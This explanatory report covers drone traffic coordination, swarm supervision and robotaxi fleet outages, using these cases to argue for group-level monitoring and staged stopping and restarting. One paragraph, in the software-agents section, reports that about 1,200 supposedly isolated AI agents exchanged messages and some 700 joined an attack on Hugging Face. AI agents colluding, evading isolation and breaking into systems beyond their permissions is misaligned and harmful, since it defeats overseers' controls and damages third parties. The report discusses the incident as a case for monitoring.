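Every provider has to exchange plans correctly with every other, and testing this by hand takes a lot of work. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, describes a session in which three providers spent an hour submitting requests from a script. All three passed, but each would have had to repeat the session whenever it changed its software. In April 2022, the open-source project InterUSS introduced automated tests of these exchanges. InterUSS began as a Linux Foundation project in 2019, and authorities can also use its tests to monitor providers after they join, according to CANSO's *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived*.

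The tests include attempts to misuse the system, such as changing a plan without permission. A sample report from InterUSS marks some checks as "pass" and others as "not tested". Anyone relying on such a report should therefore look at which checks ran and whether any failed.

In the United States, a provider applies to the FAA together with an operator that will use its service. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* lists what the provider must submit, including a passed InterUSS report and a signed agreement to join the industry's scheme. The agency assesses how much the service reduces risk, but stresses that this "is not a certification process". If satisfied, it issues a letter of acceptance, and operators can then cite the service when they apply for permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight.

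The companies wrote the governance agreement themselves, starting from a template by an international trade association. The agreement sets out how members share data and manage their operations.

### What happened around Dallas

Commercial drone routes in North Texas were beginning to overlap, and in 2023 the FAA added collisions between drones to its policy on managing drone risks. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, which summarises a Virginia Tech report, says five companies joined the scheme at first. ANRA Technologies, DroneUp, Wing and Zipline were the first to receive letters of acceptance.

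Wing says the first operational flights in shared airspace took place in June 2024, with ANRA and Manna. The FAA later authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver packages in the same airspace. The two companies had begun in separate areas, where Dallas Innovates reports they flew "thousands of flights" before the authorisation. In May 2025, Wing and another delivery company, Flytrex, began coordinating their flights automatically.

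*Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) gives the most detailed results. The two companies made about 8,000 flights in overlapping airspace around the towns of Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. They reported no airspace conflicts, although daily flights more than tripled from January to February. Both companies flew on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day. In Wylie, Wing's base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. By January 2026, the national scheme had 17 providers and operators.

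This is good evidence that competitors can exchange plans automatically every day, but weaker evidence of safety. In F3548, a conflict is an overlap between two plans. A system that refuses overlapping plans should have no conflicts, so if the companies use the term in this sense, their result mainly shows that the software worked. More useful figures would be how often a provider had to change a plan, how often drones left their boxes, and how close they came to each other. Neither McNabb nor Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) gives any of these, and the figures they give come from the companies.

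Even if there were no collisions, 8,000 flights would be too few to show that collisions are rare. The formula for clean test runs gives a 95% upper bound of one collision in about 2,700 flights, or one every ten days at the average of roughly 260 flights a day. The true rate is probably far lower, but showing that would require other evidence.

The traffic was also light. If all flights took place within ten hours a day, the two locations together averaged about 26 flights an hour. At that rate, many of the drones might have missed one another without any coordination.

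### The rules in the United States and Europe

In August 2025, the FAA proposed permanent rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight (Part 108) and for the companies that provide traffic services (Part 146). Operators currently need individual waivers or exemptions. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* explains that under Part 108 they could get ongoing approval to fly, and would have to connect to a recognised service provider. Part 146 would replace letters of acceptance with certification. A provider would also need the FAA's authorisation for each service it offers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

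*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the requirements would become stricter as risk increases. In the most dangerous settings, a drone would have to detect every other aircraft nearby. This would partly fill the gap that F3548 leaves for aircraft outside the scheme.

These rules were not yet in force in early December 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final version of Part 108 to the White House for review on 10 July but did not publish its contents. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The final rule may differ from the proposal, so a company should not yet design its operations around the proposed duties.

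The European Union has had rules for U-space since 2021. Under these rules, operators reserve airspace on a first-come, first-served basis, according to *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021). ASTM says European guidance names its F3548 standard as one possible way to comply, so weaknesses in the standard's approach could matter in Europe too.

### Forty flights replan at once

Light traffic cannot show what happens when many flight plans change at once. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre. An authority closed some airspace, as it might for an official visit, and all 40 flights planned by two providers had to replan. At the same time, a drone already in the air could no longer keep to its plan, for instance because of strong wind. It had 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted before it had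 to declare a contingency, which might mean ending its flight early.

When the 40 new plans arrived within 30 seconds, which Jessen calls a moderate load, the slowest 5% of conflict checks took about 30 seconds or longer. One such check uses up about half or more of the minute the drone has, and in that minute the drone also has to calculate a route, get the operator's approval and receive the plan by radio. If the check finds a conflict on the new route, there may be no time to try another.

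The delay results from the fifth step, in which a provider has to start again if a neighbouring plan has changed. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, a times a second on average, and a check takes d seconds. The chance of finishing before the next change is then e^(−ad). In the simulation, a provider gave up after five attempts:

| Average time between changes | Length of a check | Success at the first attempt | All five attempts fail |
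|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 s | 90% | 1 in 130,000 |
| 1 s | 1 s | 37% | 10% |
| 1 s | 2 s | 14% | 48% |

These calculations are illustrative, not Jessen's results. The trouble starts suddenly as traffic increases, like on a crowded road, even though every provider follows the protocol correctly.

Jessen ran the simulation on a single computer with the laboratory's own versions of the software, which could accept or reject a route but not look for another. Times in a real network could be quite different, and the results still need validation against real systems. But the need to start again is part of the protocol, so faster software would raise the load at which the problem begins without removing it.

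Jessen suggests synchronising the providers or prioritising urgent plans. For example, a short lock on an area would let one provider finish its check before anyone else changed a plan there. The lock would have to expire automatically, or a provider that crashed while holding it would block everyone. Priority alone might not be enough, because the airborne drone would still need up-to-date information before anyone could accept its plan.

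Another remedy would be to replan flights after random delays, as with the British car chargers. Flights that leave in an hour do not have to replan in the same half minute as a drone already in the air. If 40 new plans were spread over ten minutes, they would arrive about 15 seconds apart on average. But under first-come priority, a provider that waits may lose its place to one that doesn't. The delays would therefore have to apply to all providers, and flights might have to keep the order of their original bookings.

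### Whether first come is fair

"First come" can mean first to finish the check. In one of Jessen's examples, an operator submits its plan first, but the other provider finishes its check sooner and gets the airspace. Jessen then slowed one provider's connection to the directory in steps. When the connections were equal, the system had always rejected a flight from the other provider, but that flight became more likely to succeed as the connection slowed.

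Those flights did not conflict directly but affected each other through other flights. This can happen when flight P overlaps with Q, and Q overlaps with R. If P registers first, the system refuses Q and leaves room for R. If Q registers first, it refuses both P and R. A slow connection at the company flying P can therefore cause R to be refused, even though P and R do not overlap. A provider could also gain an advantage by moving its server closer to the directory, and an attacker could take airspace away from a company by slowing that company's connection.

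*Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* argues that designers of drone traffic systems have largely ignored strategic behaviour by operators. A company might book more airspace than it needs, or book early and cancel later, to keep a good route open. F3548 requires providers to monitor whether an operator's drones stay within their booked airspace over time. This can catch bookings that are too small, because the drones keep leaving them, but it won't catch oversized bookings, because drones can easily stay inside them.

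The 2021 edition of the ASTM standard sets no fairness requirements, though providers must log information that could support such requirements later. ASTM has since opened a revision to address priority, negotiation and fairness. Fairness also affects safety, because an operator that expects to lose its slot has a reason to file vague or excessive plans, which leave less room for drones that need to replan in flight.

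### A shared outage

F3548 is meant to be fail-safe, so a failure should interrupt service without causing danger. When a provider fails, its flights can't start. This protects drones on the ground, but any already in the air have to finish their flights or land without the provider's help.

When a provider fails, other providers can still find its flight plans in the directory, but they cannot get the details from that provider. They could safely plan through the airspace of a flight that has not started, because it can't start during the outage, but they cannot ignore one that may already be in the air. A sound rule for outages therefore has to distinguish between the two.

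The synchronised copies of the directory protect against the failure of one server, but much less against faults that affect every copy. A wrong entry, for example, can spread to all of them. InterUSS offers a free directory program as well as the tests, which makes it easier for providers to join, but a fault in the program could affect many of them. If the whole directory became unavailable while dozens of drones were in the air, none could get a new plan accepted, and some might need one at the same time.

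### Drones outside the scheme

ASTM estimates that coordinating plans reduces the probability of a mid-air collision by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. The reduction depends mainly on how many drones take part and how often they deviate from their plans.

Large reductions in collision risk require almost every drone to take part. Suppose that a participating drone meets others at random and has no other protection against collisions. If one drone in ten does not take part, one meeting in ten is with an outsider, so the scheme can cut the drone's collision risk by a factor of ten at most. A hundredfold reduction requires that outsiders account for no more than 1% of meetings, and a thousandfold reduction no more than 0.1%. Meetings with drones that have strayed from their plans count towards the same limits.

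The factor of 100 could be realistic near a delivery base, where nearly all the drones in the air may belong to participants, but it would be much less realistic over a park full of hobby drones. The proposed Part 108 would help by requiring drones to connect, but it concerns flights beyond the pilot's sight, so hobbyists who fly within sight could remain outside the scheme.

Operators must also have a way to avoid crewed aircraft, such as human observers or a detection system on the drone, whether or not they use a traffic service. The scheme does not detect obstacles either, but an authorised body can publish a restriction around a crane, and providers will pass it on to every operator whose plan crosses it. The crane in Tolleson would have appeared only if someone had reported it in the two or three hours between its arrival and the first collision.

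## Supervising the group in operation and stopping it safely

The two drones in Tolleson hit the crane during ordinary service. Sooner or later, any group will meet a situation that its tests left out. Someone then has to notice that the group is going wrong and decide what to do. This is harder than with a single machine because every unit may be working as designed, and stopping them all may do more harm than letting them carry on.

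### What to watch

An alarm that checks each vehicle separately can miss a problem in the group. Suppose an operator of robotaxis, or driverless taxis, sets an alarm for any car that stops for more than two minutes. The alarm won't sound when one car stops at a junction for ninety seconds, which is normal, but it also won't sound when forty cars stop for ninety seconds at the same time.

A group monitor counts the stops instead. Suppose that a fleet of 1,000 cars averages two such stops a minute. If the cars stop independently of one another, twelve or more stops in the same minute will happen by chance less than once a year. An alarm set at twelve would therefore almost always mean that something is affecting many cars at once. (This is an illustrative calculation. Real stops cluster in the rush hour, so the threshold should vary with the time of day.)

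Five measures are worth watching in most groups:

| Measure | What it can reveal | Why an alarm on one unit misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Density, especially near exits and junctions | A jam that is about to form | Each unit is keeping its distance |
| Share of units standing still, and where | A blocked route | Each stop is short or has a good reason |
| Units doing the same thing at the same time | A shared cause, such as a faulty update | The action is a permitted one |
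| Requests for help, and how long they wait | Too few staff for the situation | Asking for help is the correct response |
| Messages between units | Links that nobody planned | Each unit's own work looks normal |

In its OFFSET programme, the US defence research agency DARPA tested large swarms in mock towns, with the goal of launching 250 ground and air vehicles from a small area. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) explains that this area grew with each exercise, but the space per vehicle did not necessarily grow. During the final exercise, one team recorded how often and for how long vehicles blocked one another. The team then used the mission plan to check whether simulation was a valid way to study congestion.

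The display also affects which problems a supervisor can easily notice. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an OFFSET interface that lists each rover's network address and battery level beside a map of the rovers' positions. A supervisor can use such a list to find one flat battery, but needs a count of stopped rovers to notice that forty have stopped at once.

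Some group effects take weeks to appear. McDermid and Parsons give the example of a farm vehicle that always picks the same route over rough ground, until the ground turns to mud and nothing can pass. A fleet with the same preference would make the route impassable sooner, even with no fault in any vehicle. McDermid and Parsons recommend a slower analysis every day, week or month in addition to a live safety display.

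Software agents need group-level monitoring as well. In July 2026, agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated on OpenAI's premises and published a report in August, part of which is reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. An operator that relies on isolation therefore has to monitor communication across the whole group to know whether the isolation is working.

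### How many units one person can supervise

The computer scientist Julie Adams told IEEE Spectrum that older research found a person's workload rose with the number of ground robots, often reducing performance. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, she argues that delivery drones will be commercially viable at scale only if one person can be responsible for very many of them.

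OFFSET gave her a chance to test this outdoors. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the commanders of one team during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander on duty wore a virtual reality headset that showed the mock town as a model on a table, and could not see the real vehicles. Several features of the system reduced the work:

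- The team wrote a mission plan in advance. The commander could start a whole phase of it with one signal.
- For other tasks, such as surveying a building, the commander could name the task and let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby.
- The vehicles planned their own routes. Drones flew back to the launch area when they had finished, and others could take over from those with low batteries.

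Sensors on the commander's body recorded signs of effort such as heart rate, and a program used them to estimate workload every five seconds. Of the 12,181 estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range. If each estimate represents five seconds, that is about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time", and still completed their missions.

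The evidence supports a narrower answer than the plain yes the researchers give to the question in their title. One trained person could direct the swarm, but other people were needed to keep it running. They changed the drones' batteries and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the exercise had put out of action. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system and normally used it for several hours a week. The program that estimated their workload was trained on a different task, supervising one simulated aircraft, and it used a modelled value for visual effort instead of a measurement.

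The low average may also hide overload at the moments that matter most for safety. A few minutes of overload do little harm while the swarm surveys empty buildings but could be disastrous when twenty drones lose contact.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how a second OFFSET team used the same exercise to investigate whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. The Norwegian trainees in the 2026 study of swarm coordination had only three drones and still misunderstood one another's messages, so the number of vehicles is evidently a poor measure of how hard the job is.

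The number of units one person can supervise depends on how often the units need help and for how long. Suppose each car needs two minutes of help after every four hours of driving. One person working without a break could then look after at most 121 cars. If the cars need that help after every 20 minutes of driving, the limit falls to 11. An operator that staffs for a normal day may therefore have far too few people when the cars need help more often.

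### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 cars in the area.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that each car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns. Sometimes the car also sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully. But so many requests came in at around the same time that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the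 congestion.

According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and said that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. Some accounts describe the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars. That seems too many for the local fleet, so many cars probably stopped more than once.

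Besides slowing traffic, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transport authority. One was the substation fire, so the cars were hindering the people trying to end the emergency. Meanwhile, an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. The hotline was the backup for when a car got in the way, and it became overloaded at the same time as the help for the cars.

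The cars also got in one another's way. Six blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. Stanford CIS points out in a commentary that some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if remote staff treat each car as independent. If car A blocks car B and B asks for help first, the staff member who answers B can't do anything useful until someone has moved A.

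Waymo promised to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, adapt the confirmation checks to its larger fleet, improve its emergency procedures and continue to train first responders. By March 2026 it said it had also improved its ability to bring in extra staff, but Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) notes that it gave no numbers. The same report puts the number of remote assistants at about 70, in the United States and the Philippines. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the turn of the year, which is about 36 cars for each assistant if all the assistants worked at once.

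Waymo's explanation fits the events, but it comes only from the company and leaves out how many requests arrived, how long they waited and how many people were answering them, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes are sufficient. Having the cars request fewer checks also adds risk. If one check in 1,000 prevents a dangerous move, dropping 2,000 checks allows two such moves on average. Waymo may well have records showing that the checks rarely mattered, and publishing those records would make its case much stronger.

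### How a queue for help gets out of hand

A simple queue, with illustrative figures rather than Waymo's, shows why the delays became so long. If 1,000 cars ask for help at once, each needs two minutes, and 20 people are on duty, the 2,000 minutes of work will keep those people busy for 100 minutes. The average car waits 49 minutes and the last ones wait 98.

The calculation assumes that each car requests help only once. When traffic lights are out across a city, a car may soon need help again. If each car requests help again after 20 minutes of driving, the queue never clears. The staff can release ten cars a minute, so only about 200 cars are moving at any time and the other 800 are standing still. On a normal day, with one request per car every four hours, the same staff would be busy less than half of the time.

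The operator can restore the balance in three ways:

- It can bring in more people. It would need at least 91 instead of 20, and they would have to be available within minutes.
- It can make the cars ask less often. If they ask a tenth as often, ten people are enough.
- It can take cars off the road. Twenty people can keep up with about 220 cars.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The example suggests that backup staff alone would be an expensive solution. It also shows why AERoS is right to include demands on people's attention among its safety requirements. An operator can calculate before deployment how many requests its staff can handle, then monitor whether the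 fleet is approaching that number.

### More stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu came to a halt in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. A message on one passenger's screen said help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some people spent nearly two hours in the cars.

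Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure" without explaining it. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's central computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also says other drivers rear-ended some of them. The commentary cites no source for this, and Baidu had not published a cause by early September.

On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power while they waited, and crews had to tow them away, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the stranded cars blocked the road for hours. The cars that had lost power in the jam then made it worse. Barmann (2026)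 reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor raised the matter with the state.

Each stoppage had a different trigger, so fixing the response to dark traffic lights could not have prevented the other two. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the December power cut that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Such a test would have to cover the whole fleet, with staff responding slowly, roads blocked and no network.

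### Ways to intervene short of stopping

An operator who sees trouble coming has several choices before a complete stop, and each can cause problems of its own.

Slowing the units gives people more time to react. At half the speed, a car needs only a quarter of the braking distance. But each trip takes twice as long, so if the operator keeps sending out cars at the same rate, there will soon be twice as many on the road. An operator who slows the cars therefore usually has to start fewer new trips as well. Some units can't slow down much, such as fixed-wing drones, which need speed to stay in the air.

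Keeping units apart, or away from a particular place, works well when the operator knows where the danger is. San Francisco now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo. An authority can also bar units from a whole type of road. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway driving in November 2026 after a ban in California. Closing one area pushes traffic into the surrounding streets, so the operator needs to watch traffic density there.

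Reducing the number of machines in operation is most useful before trouble starts. Waymo says that as a storm approached San Francisco on 18 November 2026, it reduced its fleet and then paused the service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* mentions one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that broke down elsewhere. This looks far better than what happened in the December power cut, although the two events are too different for a fair comparison. Bringing cars in as a group can also cause a jam. In December, Waymo returned its cars to their depots in waves, but a video from that day still showed what its narrator called "absolute mayhem" outside one depot.

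Handing over control suits a few units at a time. The monitored fallback does this automatically inside each unit by switching to a simpler controller. Handing over to a person adds the risk of human error. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk's self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026), remote staff crashed a car at low speed in two of the 17 robotaxi incidents that Tesla had reported by June 2026. Blasting News reports that a remote assistant told a Waymo car to drive past a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

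On at least six occasions in the months before March 2026, police or firefighters had to move Waymo cars themselves. In one case, a highway patrol officer drove a car off a motorway about half an hour after the call for help. The head of San Francisco's emergency department said her crews were becoming the company's default roadside assistance. Fleet operators should not count on this help in a disaster, when the same crews have more urgent work.

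These choices help only if someone makes them early. At 4 p.m. on the day of the power cut, Waymo told a newspaper that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine, and at 6 p.m. Waymo paused its service. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which reconstructs the exchange, suggests that the mayor did not learn of the pause right away. More than two hours later, he was still asking whether the cars were off the roads.

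Agreeing on thresholds in advance would make that decision somewhat easier. For example, an operator might stop accepting new trips once cars wait more than one minute for help, and start bringing cars in once the wait exceeds three minutes. The plan should also name who gives the order and whom they have to tell.

### When stopping is the hazard

A machine that takes up space can block someone's path when it stops, unlike the trading programs that stopped for five seconds in 2010. A stationary car is fairly safe in a parking bay but dangerous in the middle lane of a ring road, and if it blocks an ambulance it endangers people nowhere near it. An aircraft has even fewer options. McDermid and Parsons note that a drone that loses contact may be safer flying on to an intermediate landing place, or finishing its mission if it is close to an airport, than aborting the flight.

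The designer therefore has to specify where each unit should stop and how long it can stay there. McDermid and Parsons suggest that sites mark "muster points" on their maps, where autonomous machines can go in an emergency. For a group, these places also need enough room. If 60 cars all head for the nearest lay-by, which has space for ten, the other 50 will queue on the road. The operator has to assign cars to different places, or give them a rule for choosing another when the first is full. In December, Waymo's chief executive described a similar choice, telling the mayor that, given the congestion, it was sometimes better for cars to pull over than to drive back to base.

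Losing the network is the hardest case, because the operator can no longer assign anything. If every car stops as soon as it loses contact, one network failure can leave hundreds of cars stationary, but a car that drives on can't receive an order to stop. McDermid and Parsons describe a compromise in which the machine tolerates a short loss of contact, then carries out a prepared manoeuvre that leaves it somewhere people can recover it. According to the commentary on Wuhan, the final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard similarly requires an automated car to find a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

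Like the emergency landings of the Melbourne drones, such a manoeuvre can go wrong when many units carry it out together. If 200 cars pull over within a minute on the same main road, they may fill the lane that ambulances need. A simulation of the fleet would show this if the team cut the connection to every simulated car at once.

### Starting again

Suppose that the operator has stopped all 1,000 cars safely and the power comes back. If it restarts them together and each needs a two-minute check, the queue of 100 minutes returns, this time with the operator as its cause. Releasing 50 cars every ten minutes would keep the 20 staff busy for only half of the time and leave them room for surprises. The whole restart would take a little over three hours. (This is an illustration, too.)

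The order in which the cars leave matters as well as the pace, because cars that block others have to go first. If four cars stand in a ring round a block, each blocked by the one in front, none can leave first and someone has to move one by hand. After a long wait, some cars will also have too little charge to finish a trip, and sending those out would repeat the trouble of 4 July.

People near the machines need protection during a restart. Someone has to confirm that a machine's autonomy is off after an accident, and before towing or cleaning. McDermid and Parsons add that nobody should be able to switch it back on remotely by mistake. Otherwise, a firefighter could be leaning into a car when the command to restart the fleet arrives. McDermid and Parsons also want sites to preserve the state of the software for investigators, because a hurried restart could overwrite it.

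A repair also makes the restart riskier, because the repaired fleet differs from the one the team tested. If some cars miss the update, two versions will be on the road together. McDermid and Parsons ask for update procedures that cover mixed fleets and let the operator reverse a change.

The time taken to restart has varied widely. Waymo resumed service a day after the power cut. In Wuhan, Baidu's cars returned after about four months, in August, and only in some outer districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Starting with a few cars on simple roads is sensible, but trouble-free trips there can't show that the original fault is gone. If a lost connection was the cause, as the commentary claims, a better test would be to cut the connection to a group of cars on a closed road and see where they stop.
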